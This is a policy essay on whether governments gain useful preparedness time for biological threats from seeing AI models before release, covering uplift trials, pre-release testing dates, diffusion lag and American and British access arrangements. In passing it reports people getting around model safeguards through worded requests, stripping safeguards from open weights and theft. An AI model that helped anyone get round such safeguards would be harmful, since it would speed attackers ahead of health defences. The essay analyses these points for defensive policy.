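# Biosecurity preparedness lead time as a reason for governments to know unreleased AI capabilities

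## What would governments be told, and what could they do with it?

Biosecurity is the effort to stop people from making, acquiring or releasing harmful biological agents, and to limit the damage if someone succeeds. Since about 2023 it has overlapped with the oversight of artificial intelligence, because a capable enough AI model might help people do biological work they could not otherwise do. The few companies that build the most capable models test them before releasing them to the public. One argument for letting governments see the models at that stage is that protective measures against biological attack are slow to put in place. An agency that learned in advance that a coming model made attacks easier could begin tightening controls on synthetic DNA, ordering vaccines or widening disease surveillance before the model was in general use. The value of that head start depends on what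 the agency would learn, when it would learn it, and what it could do in response.

### Uplift

The agency would most want to know the model's *uplift*, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available sources. A model that recites a textbook, for example, gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Researchers therefore measure uplift by giving one group of people the model and another group only the internet, and setting both the same tasks.

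*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews the trials so far. An OpenAI trial of GPT-4 with 100 participants found at most a mild gain that was not statistically significant. A randomised study of 153 people found that models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, though novices who used them got somewhat further through the intermediate steps. In a 2026 study of computer-only tasks, novices with a model were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. The reviewers conclude that AI currently helps much more with analysis than with laboratory work, where practical skill counts. That is probably the best reading of the evidence, but the laboratory trial used models that are now more than a year old.

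Uplift also varies with the user. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, since they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Specialists mostly gain speed. A state laboratory gains little relative to what it can already do, although even a small gain there could matter a good deal. An official told only that a model gives uplift would not know which users to worry about.

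### Two kinds of model

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions, write code and plan work in almost any field. A *biological design tool* is an AI model, trained on biological data such as protein or genome sequences, that predicts how molecules behave or proposes new ones. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, Stanford University and Nvidia, is a well-known example.

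*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that general-purpose models put existing knowledge within reach of more people, and that future design tools could help someone produce a more harmful or even a new pathogen. The division between the two is less clear than it was. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, worries most that an AI agent, meaning a general-purpose model that carries out multi-step work by itself, could choose and operate a design tool for a user who lacks the training to do so.

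Governments can get early knowledge of general-purpose models more easily than of biological design tools, more because of who makes them than what they do. A government can reach an agreement with a handful of frontier companies, but not with everyone who builds design tools. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries; of those the analysts classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. CSIS recommends that the American government also test the leading design tools, including non-commercial ones. For now, though, advance notice mostly covers general-purpose models.

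### A model's life, and when a government could learn of it

The developer trains the model on large amounts of data over weeks or months. Companies increasingly run safety tests throughout this period, not only before launch, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The results are rough because the model is unfinished, and they stay inside the company unless it chooses to share them.

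Staff often use a new model internally before any customer does. Before widening internal use of GPT-6.2 Astra, its November 2026 flagship, OpenAI assessed the model's behaviour and built a central system that can monitor and stop its tasks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). The capability already exists at this stage, so an employee could misuse it or a thief could steal it. A government could in principle learn of it then, some time before launch.

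Around this stage the developer also compares test results with its *capability thresholds*, the levels of dangerous ability at which its own safety policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High for biology and chemistry and at Critical for cybersecurity.

GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model OpenAI launched in October 2026, shows how the company reaches such a verdict. The model got 78.3% of the questions right on a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk. Because safety training can hide what a model knows, OpenAI then recalculated the score with every refusal counted as a correct answer. The result was 85.0%, above its indicative mark of 80% for High. After that adjustment, the model passed the mark on three of four tests, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología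 que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), and OpenAI kept the High classification. The company cautions that these tests measure particular abilities and do not fully assess the capacity to cause biological harm. A government told only that a model is rated High would not know which pathogen, which kind of attacker or which step of an attack to prepare for.

*Outside testing.* Some developers let a government body or an independent group examine the model shortly before launch. This and the developer's own tests together make up *pre-release evaluation*. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates of one such examination. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, received access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions of the model on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the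 model on 17 November, 22 days after SecureBio first received access and four days after the final report. The testers had several versions, including one without its biological safeguards, so they could separate what the model was able to do from what it would do for an ordinary customer. The underlying ability matters more for long-term preparation, because safeguards may fail and other developers may not apply them.

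*Limited access.* A developer may first give a model only to customers it has approved. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because of its skill at finding security flaws. GPT-Rosalind-6 also goes only to approved organisations, and Infobae describes a separate route for government bodies, limited to approved uses in biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence. An agency with this kind of access can use the model as well as hear about it. Limited access does not always come before public release, however. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same trained parameters as GPT-6 Astra, which was already public, but differs in what it will answer and who may use it. The restricted period can also be short. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reports that OpenAI put comparable cybersecurity capabilities on open sale two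 weeks after restricting them to vetted security teams.

*Public release.* On launch day the developer usually publishes a system card, which reports its safety tests and their results. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, is dated the day of the model's release. From then on, a government knows no more about the model than anyone else who reads the card. A government's *notice* is the time between its learning of a capability and the public release.

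*An open-weight equal.* Some months later, another developer may publish an *open-weight model* of similar ability, which anyone can download, run and alter. No company can then withdraw it or enforce its refusals. The *diffusion lag* is the time between a capability's first public release and its arrival in models that no developer can restrict. The British government's AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute measured only cyber skills, and biological ability may spread faster or more slowly. The policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the whole period between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability.

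### The two testing bodies

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is responsible for the testing. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. In autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its earlier assessments still use the name CAISI.

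NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's task as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NIST lists the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies among the bodies the center is to work with, but not the Department of Health and Human Services, which runs the national stockpile of medicines. The list may be incomplete, but the omission is awkward for an argument about health preparedness.

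According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute so that officials would "understand what each new model is capable of" (UK government, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*). The institute says it tests leading systems before release and informs policymakers in Britain and allied governments. In October 2026 ministers promised it a further £120 million, but funding does not guarantee access to models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not give the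 institute its Mythos 5.1 model before launch in September 2026, although it had let American bodies test the model.

### What a warned government could do

**Synthesis screening** acts earliest. Laboratories routinely buy synthetic DNA and RNA made to order. Under screening, the supplier checks the customer's identity and the order's contents before making or shipping anything. It looks for *sequences of concern*, which are genetic sequences that contribute to the harm done by a pathogen or toxin. Chan and colleagues regard this as the natural place for a safeguard because it is where a digital sequence becomes a physical molecule. Much current screening relies on official lists of known agents, and CSIS argues that fixed lists will become less effective as design tools improve. Screening can prevent an attack, but it cannot help with an outbreak already under way.

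**Medical countermeasures** are vaccines, drugs, tests and protective devices used when people face exposure or are already ill. A vaccine given in time prevents infection or makes it milder, a drug treats the patient, and a test shows doctors whom to treat or isolate. Most vaccines and many drugs work against one pathogen or a family of related ones, so a government that buys them in advance has to guess which pathogens it will face. Buying respirators requires no such guess because they filter the air whatever is in it. Measures that don't depend on the pathogen are called *agent-agnostic*. The detail a warning needs therefore depends on the countermeasure. News that a model is unusually good at virology might justify buying respirators, but it would hardly help anyone choose a vaccine.

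**Disease surveillance** aims to detect a release or a natural outbreak before it has spread far. Health agencies collect doctors' reports, laboratory results, hospital admissions and sewage samples, and look for anything unusual. Early detection allows isolation, treatment and vaccination to start sooner. Most laboratory tests check for specific pathogens, but *metagenomic sequencing* reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for. Britain's October 2026 package included £100 million for a national laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

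### Why the measures take time

All of these measures take time to start working after an official becomes worried. Someone with the authority to act has to accept the evidence and choose a response, often while other programs compete for the same budget. The response then needs funding. One proposal connected with the American government's AI Action Plan of 2025 is a database to support synthesis screening, and the Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* says Congress would probably have to act before the database had adequate funding. If a measure is to bind companies, officials must write rules, consult on them and find a way to enforce them. Manufacturers need trials, factories and raw materials before they can deliver a vaccine. Even finished products protect nobody until people use them. DNA suppliers have to install the new screening software, hospitals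 have to train staff, and the public has to accept the vaccine. Some of these steps can overlap, but others can't start until earlier ones are finished. The new British laboratory had a budget line in October 2026, but a working detection network was still a long way off.

The *lead time* of a measure is the time it takes to decide on it plus the time from the decision until it works at the scale needed. Early knowledge of a model does little to shorten the later steps, but it can let a government start sooner. The two open questions are how long each measure takes and how much of that time a government gains by learning of a capability before everyone else.

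## How does the argument for early knowledge work?

### Why restriction only buys time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner thinks the risk of bioterrorism probably does not require keeping capable AI models out of most people's hands indefinitely. She expects such a regime to fail, and to become more intrusive as it fails. She shares the worries that lead many people to support one, namely that a single attack could kill millions, that someone would attempt one if AI made it easy enough, and that society could not reliably stop it.

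Toner's reason is that training the best model gets more expensive every year, so only a few companies can do it, but once someone has reached a given level of performance, the cost of reaching it again falls fast. This matters because a bioterrorist needs only a model that is good enough, not the best one. Toner asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that real nuclear controls were costly, and that they worked as well as they did partly because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

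The evidence on cost supports her. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training GPT-3 in 2020 took at least $4.6 million of computing. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Running a model has also become cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. None of these figures is specific to biology.

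*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of more efficient computing. More people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and anyone with a fixed budget can reach a higher level (the performance effect). The biggest spender therefore tends to reach a new capability first, and others follow as it gets cheaper.

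Toner's adaptation buffer is the period when people can see what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. For biosecurity, she suggests tighter DNA screening, countermeasures that work against many pathogens, factories that can scale up quickly, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease detection. She says that she is not a biosecurity expert and that the list is only a sketch.

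Toner also sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of new capabilities, which she supports for limited periods, or researchers can get better at forecasting dangerous capabilities, so that preparation starts sooner. Pre-release evaluation mainly helps with the second, but a good forecast can be public and can come before any model has the capability. In 2025 she thought this had already happened for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. If she was right, a private briefing on the next model would mostly confirm a warning that governments already had. A briefing would be more useful for a capability that nobody had predicted.

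Toner doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough. The necessary defences might be too hard to build in time, or several new threats might arrive within a few years of each other. Someone might also find a technique that makes models already in circulation much more dangerous, which would leave hardly any buffer. She claims only that using the time well is a better bet than trying to restrict access forever. I think the evidence on cost supports this, but it doesn't show whether a government could get a vaccine ready in time.

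### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues made a similar but more structured case a year earlier. They distinguish changing which AI capabilities exist, and who can use them, from changing the rest of society so that those capabilities do less harm. They call the second approach adaptation, by analogy with climate policy, where building sea walls is a separate task from cutting emissions.

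"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" traces harm through five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Adaptation can act on the last three. *Avoidance* makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive. *Defence* makes an attempt less likely to succeed. *Remedy* limits the damage after an attempt succeeds.

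The scheme's worked examples are election manipulation, cyberattacks on infrastructure and loss of control to AI decision-makers, so applying it to biology takes some interpretation. If the initial harm is the first infections, screening DNA orders is avoidance, while respirators and vaccines given beforehand are defence. Disease surveillance is mostly remedy, as are treatment and emergency vaccination. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also sorts protective measures by function, including those that resist a shock before it occurs and those that keep society working during one.

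I find the scheme most useful for thinking about deadlines. An avoidance measure has to work before the attacker reaches the step it blocks. Stricter screening can't stop an order that has already shipped, even if the attack is months away. A remedy can still save many lives if it arrives several weeks into an outbreak.

Bernardi and colleagues also argue that early knowledge gives people a more accurate picture of the threat and more time to respond. As an example, they cite the American research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H, which funded work on hardening infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread widely. They would start collecting information even before a model exists, for instance by having developers register large training runs. This would give a government earlier but vaguer notice, since a registered training run shows that a large model is coming but very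 little about what it will do in biology.

### What has to be true

The case for telling governments before release needs more than either work argues for. It rests on five premises:

1. A coming model will give someone substantial biological uplift, and tests before release can reveal it.
2. Restrictions will delay attackers' access to that capability but won't prevent it permanently.
3. Some protective measures reduce the harm even when the capability is widely available.
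4. Those measures take long enough that starting a few months sooner makes a real difference.
5. Governments would start sooner if they knew sooner, and would not have started anyway.

Toner and Bernardi et al. make a good case for the second and third claims. Whether a model will give substantial uplift is an empirical question, which trials so far have not settled for laboratory work.

The last premise seems to me the weakest, because it holds only if officials who are unwilling to act on years of public evidence would act on a private test result pointing the same way. Ministers do sometimes respond to a confidential briefing after ignoring a published chart, but anyone making the argument should show that this would happen here. The claim that a few months matter is easier to examine, because it is mostly arithmetic.

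### The arithmetic

Let N be the notice a government gets before public release, D the diffusion lag, and L the lead time of a protective measure. Let P be the time an attacker needs to prepare after getting free use of the capability.

Start the clock on the day the government learns of the capability. The public release comes after N months. A model that no developer can restrict arrives after N + D months, and an attack could follow after N + D + P months. If officials begin considering a measure on the first day, it works after L months. So the measure is ready in time if

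N + D + P ≥ L

A government that learns of the capability only on release day has N fewer months to prepare, so it is ready in time only if D + P ≥ L. Early notice therefore changes the outcome only when D + P < L ≤ N + D + P.

Suppose N is 2 months, D is 4 and P is 6. These figures are illustrative, not estimates. The government has 12 months if it learns about the capability early and 10 if it doesn't.

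| Lead time of the measure | With 2 months' notice | With no notice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | ready 9 months early | ready 7 months early |
| 11 months | ready 1 month early | 1 month late |
| 12 months | ready just in time | 2 months late |
| 29 months | 17 months late | 19 months late |

With or without early knowledge, the three-month measure is ready in time and the 29-month measure is late. Early knowledge changes the outcome only for measures that take more than 10 months and no more than 12. A longer diffusion lag would shift that range without widening it, while more notice would widen it. With six months' notice, the range would run from 10 months to 16.

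This way of counting understates the value of early knowledge, because being 17 months late is better than being 19 months late. If an attack were equally likely in every month of the unprotected period, two months' notice would remove about a tenth of the risk in that period. A half-built surveillance network might also detect an attack. Early knowledge therefore has some value even for slow measures, though it would not have them in place on time, which is what people usually mean by being ready.

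Nobody will know D or P in advance, either. If N stays at 2 and P at 6, but D is equally likely to be any whole number of months from 2 to 8, an 11-month measure is ready in four of the seven cases without notice and in six with it. A 14-month measure is ready in one case without notice and in three with it, while the 29-month measure is late in every case. When D is uncertain, notice can help more measures, but only by improving their odds of being ready.

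Recent work on open-weight models uses related ideas. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the risk of releasing such a model depend partly on whether defences improve and spread faster than the capability reaches attackers, so the same release could be acceptable in a well-prepared society but not in a less prepared one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) presents a formal model of the downsides and benefits of release. For releases that give selected users access first, it has separate terms for how long that period lasts and how fast defenders put protections in place. Early warning needs the same distinction, because a long warning helps little if nobody acts on it. The model also gives each adversary its own waiting time for a substitute. A state that can train its own models may wait much less than a group that has to download one, so D differs between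 attackers.

### When attackers don't have to wait

The example assumes that nobody can misuse the capability until an open-weight model has it, which holds only if the original developer's safeguards work. If people can get around them on launch day, D is effectively zero for those people. The government in the example then has eight months with notice and six without, so the 12-month measure is late in both cases.

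Bernardi and colleagues give several reasons to expect that safeguards won't prevent all misuse. Some developers release models without safeguards, small teams can cheaply remove them from a model whose parameters they have, and cleverly worded requests get past many safeguards on closed models. A developer that improves its safeguards therefore also gives health agencies more time to prepare.

Theft can make D negative. If someone steals the model a month before its release, the sum becomes 2 − 1 + 6, or seven months. Bernardi and colleagues mention a milder case, in which Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company made it available to researchers on request. Early misuse has a similar but smaller effect, since a customer may get some of the help they want before the developer notices and closes the account.

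P is also uncertain. An attacker might begin preparing with an older model, so that P overlaps with D instead of following it. A model that makes an attack easier may well make the preparation quicker too, so an estimate of P based on past attackers is probably too long. However, the inequality describes the fastest capable attacker. Most people who might want to attempt an attack would be slower, and many would fail.

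### The software precedent

Software companies have already been through something similar. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company gave early access to 11 outside partners, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable tool.

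Some government agencies got access to Mythos earlier than others. Anthropic briefed senior American officials before the announcement, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) was using the model by mid-April, and its British counterparts said they had access through UK AISI, according to an Axios *Scoop* (2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American banks and power companies defend themselves, had only been briefed, and a second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that it had no access in late April. CISA got full access in June but still had no clear guidance from the White House on how to use the model, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

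In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. By that estimate, the first partners had roughly 8 to 14 months from the April announcement to prepare their defences. For some flaws, they may have had no head start. The Next Web reports that Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect one of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. However, detecting a single known flaw is easier than searching whole systems for unknown ones.

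The partners found problems quickly. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), and Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Repairs to open-source software went much more slowly, because volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. A patch for a serious flaw took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

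Anthropic said the patch count was low partly because many reports were recent and partly because the count missed some repairs. The security expert Bruce Schneier was unconvinced. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called it a big problem that the company withheld the details and expected people to trust it. The count has grown since. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) listed 5,087 reported flaws of all severities on 2 November, of which maintainers had patched 629, or about one in eight. New reports keep arriving, so the eventual share should be higher, though a patch protects only the people who install it.

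The programme gave defenders a head start, and some of them used it well. It also showed that even in software, where a repair can take only days, much work remains between learning of a problem and fixing it everywhere.

### A "Bio Mythos"

SecureBio, which tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, wants governments to prepare for a similar moment in biology. *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, its paper on the subject, calls the early access to Mythos an "ad hoc success" because it depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. When Anthropic released a related model, Fable, to the public two months later, the government improvised its restrictions. SecureBio fears the government will improvise again when a model develops dangerous biological capabilities, which the group thinks its index of models' biological abilities suggests will happen.

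The essay asks for three things:

- Independent evaluators should get meaningful access to frontier models. The government could require biological testing of any model it buys or uses, and give some legal protection to developers that submit models for testing and fix the problems found.
- Biological tests should follow common standards, so that scores for different models are comparable.
- Developers should not give unverified users advanced biological capabilities by default.

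SecureBio is itself an evaluator and would presumably benefit from the first of these, although that doesn't make the proposal wrong. Independent testing could increase N, and common standards would make the warning more reliable. Limits on access could increase D, at least among developers that obey them. Nothing on the list shortens L. The essay also doesn't say who would declare that a model had crossed the line or what should happen next, and most of the lead time begins at that point.

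The comparison with Mythos is weakest on the response to a warning. A software warning can identify the program and the faulty code. The same model can often help write the repair, and copying the repaired program costs almost nothing. A report of high biological uplift may not identify anything so specific. The closest equivalent to a software patch is probably an update to the screening software of a DNA supplier that already checks its orders. A law requiring every supplier to check its orders would take much longer, as would a new vaccine.

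War on the Rocks (2026) argues that mRNA manufacturing could greatly shorten the time needed to develop countermeasures, which has traditionally been months. The article also says that detecting an attack and getting vaccines to people are harder problems.

AI companies are trying to give biological defenders a head start too. OpenAI introduced the first GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 and announced a programme called Rosalind Biodefense the following month, according to its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*. The programme gives trusted countermeasure developers and government partners access to the model, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. This is the closest counterpart to Project Glasswing. It may reduce L a little by speeding up the design of a drug or a test, but I expect it to do much less to speed up clinical trials and legislation.

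Biology gives the defender one advantage over software. An AI model can attack a computer system directly, so P in software may be close to zero. A biological attacker has to obtain materials and do practical laboratory work, as SecureBio notes, and that takes time. A long lead time therefore does not by itself prove that a biological defence would come too late. Even so, a RAND report of August 2025, as summarised in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, concludes that the attacker currently has the advantage in biology.

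## How long before release do governments learn what a model can do?

Governments rarely say when they learned what a particular model could do. Most of the dates come from company announcements, testers' reports and ministers' answers to Parliament. Governments had about four to nine weeks' notice in the cases where it can be calculated from those dates. For several important models, there isn't enough public information to calculate it.

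The developer nearly always knows first what a model can do, because it tests the model during training. These tests give it "early and regular snapshots" of the model's abilities, according to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). A government that receives a model before release still needs time to find out what it can do. Anyone who waited for SecureBio's final report on GPT-6.2 Astra had only four days' notice before the model's release.

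### What American agencies get

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements also cover testing after release, so the total may include evaluations of models already on the market.

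The terms are good for finding out what a model can do, because developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, the center can test in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. However, NIST's announcement doesn't mention a minimum number of days. A company could provide a model two months or two days before launch, and either would count as pre-release access. The announcement also doesn't mention Meta or any Chinese developer, so a powerful model from one of them could be released without notice.

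Short access can still help the developer. In 2025 CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which summarises a company post. A health agency needs far more notice than engineers need to fix a product, and nothing in the published terms suggests that anyone timed these tests with health agencies in mind.

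Officials can sometimes get more time before a model's general release by asking for a limited preview first, if the company agrees. Before launching GPT-5.6 in June 2026, OpenAI showed the American government its plans and the models' capabilities. At the government's request, it then started with a limited preview for a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to officials. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default".

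The center's position has since become less certain. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November 2026 that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* worry that political pressure could alter or mute the center's findings, while others think the move could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. Neither outcome would change when developers give the center their models.

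### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models before release. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text, which sets out the following process:

1. Agencies build a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities".
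2. The director of the NSA uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
5. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The order says that none of this authorises a compulsory licence or approval for a new model.

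Under the order, the 30 days in the fourth step end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. News reports often describe the step as 30 days before release. If the partners had the model to themselves for a month, the government would have about 60 days' notice of the public release. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered the government one week would still be following the order. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft had a 90-day window.

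The order does not mention biology, and its benchmark measures hacking. The order names the departments responsible for the Treasury, defence, homeland security and commerce but not the Department of Health and Human Services, though it allows coordination with other agencies "as appropriate". The government might still see some biologically capable models early, because a general-purpose model that is very good at hacking may well be good at biology too. OpenAI, for example, rated GPT-6.2 Astra highly on both. But a biological design tool would be very unlikely to qualify, however dangerous it was.

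The choice of trusted partners has the same limitation. Under the order, they are meant to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, so banks and power companies are obvious candidates, unlike DNA suppliers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the government for publishing no criteria for choosing them, and objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The group wants federally funded research centres to check the assessments, and accepts that this would take more time. Under a 30-day limit, extra checking would make the findings more reliable but leave less time to act on them.

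The administration finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August, but the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House also would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would use it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. CBS News found that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, describes the tests as cybersecurity assessments, which matches the order. The framework could also cover biology, but no public evidence suggests that it does.

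OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through the administration's voluntary review before its release in September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the review a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Neither he nor the administration has said publicly which days the review covered or what officials did with the results.

A bill in Congress would make early access compulsory and include biological risks in the reviews. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* says that developers would have to give the NSA access before a covered model's first release, and again after substantial changes. The reviews would cover serious cyber threats and help with chemical, biological or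 radiological weapons. They would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

This would fix the order's most obvious weakness, which is that a company can ignore it. It might not provide much more time, though. The review period is long enough to decide whether a product is safe to release, and the bill's main remedy is to make the developer follow the NSA's recommendations. But even the full 60 days would be a short time to prepare hospitals or DNA suppliers. The bill was still before House committees in mid-November.

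### What Britain gets

UK AISI also relies on voluntary agreements. Google DeepMind gave it access to Gemini 3 before release. When an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models, the minister replied that the government does not give a running commentary on the models it tests (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). There may be good commercial reasons for this policy, but it makes it hard to measure how much notice the British government gets before a model is released.

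In the first half of 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. A minister told the House of Lords that the institute later tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their launch in June.

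Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the official record of that exchange, also gives some idea of how ministers used the warning. One peer said the institute had found ways around the models' safeguards, including flaws that could expose instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the product anyway. The minister did not address the claim about dangerous substances. She said the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators, and described basic security measures that would make the models less effective in an attack. She mentioned no similar advice to health agencies or DNA suppliers. They may have received some, but cyber defence had an obvious agency to deliver the advice and simple measures to recommend.

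In September the institute's access became less reliable. It had already gone without access to Mythos 5.1 when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that, according to an American official, the administration wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* notes that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg.

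The official claimed that this had been American policy for every new frontier model. But the institute's director told a parliamentary committee that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, ITPro reported, so any such policy had not always kept the institute out. Both accounts could be true if American testers went first, but Britain would still lose time. If a developer allowed four weeks for government testing and the Americans used three, the institute would have one week left.

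On 12 October, Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google had announced Argon 12 days earlier, and Narayan did not say when the institute had received it. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls the testing a reversal of the September policy. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* is more cautious, noting that the announcement did not name every model and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

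### What developers have to report

Some laws require developers to give a government some information before they release a model or while they are using it internally, but none guarantees a specific warning about biological risks months in advance.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to requiring disclosure before release, through its rules on internal use. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with biological weapons. But if a company starts using a model internally just after sending a quarterly summary and releases it eight weeks later, the next summary will arrive after the release. The summaries also address risk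 from the company's own use of the model rather than what outsiders could do with it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its shortest deadline requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours. If an incident happens during internal use, the state could learn of it before the model is released. But a high score on a biology test would not normally count as an incident, so this requirement will rarely give health agencies the warning they need.

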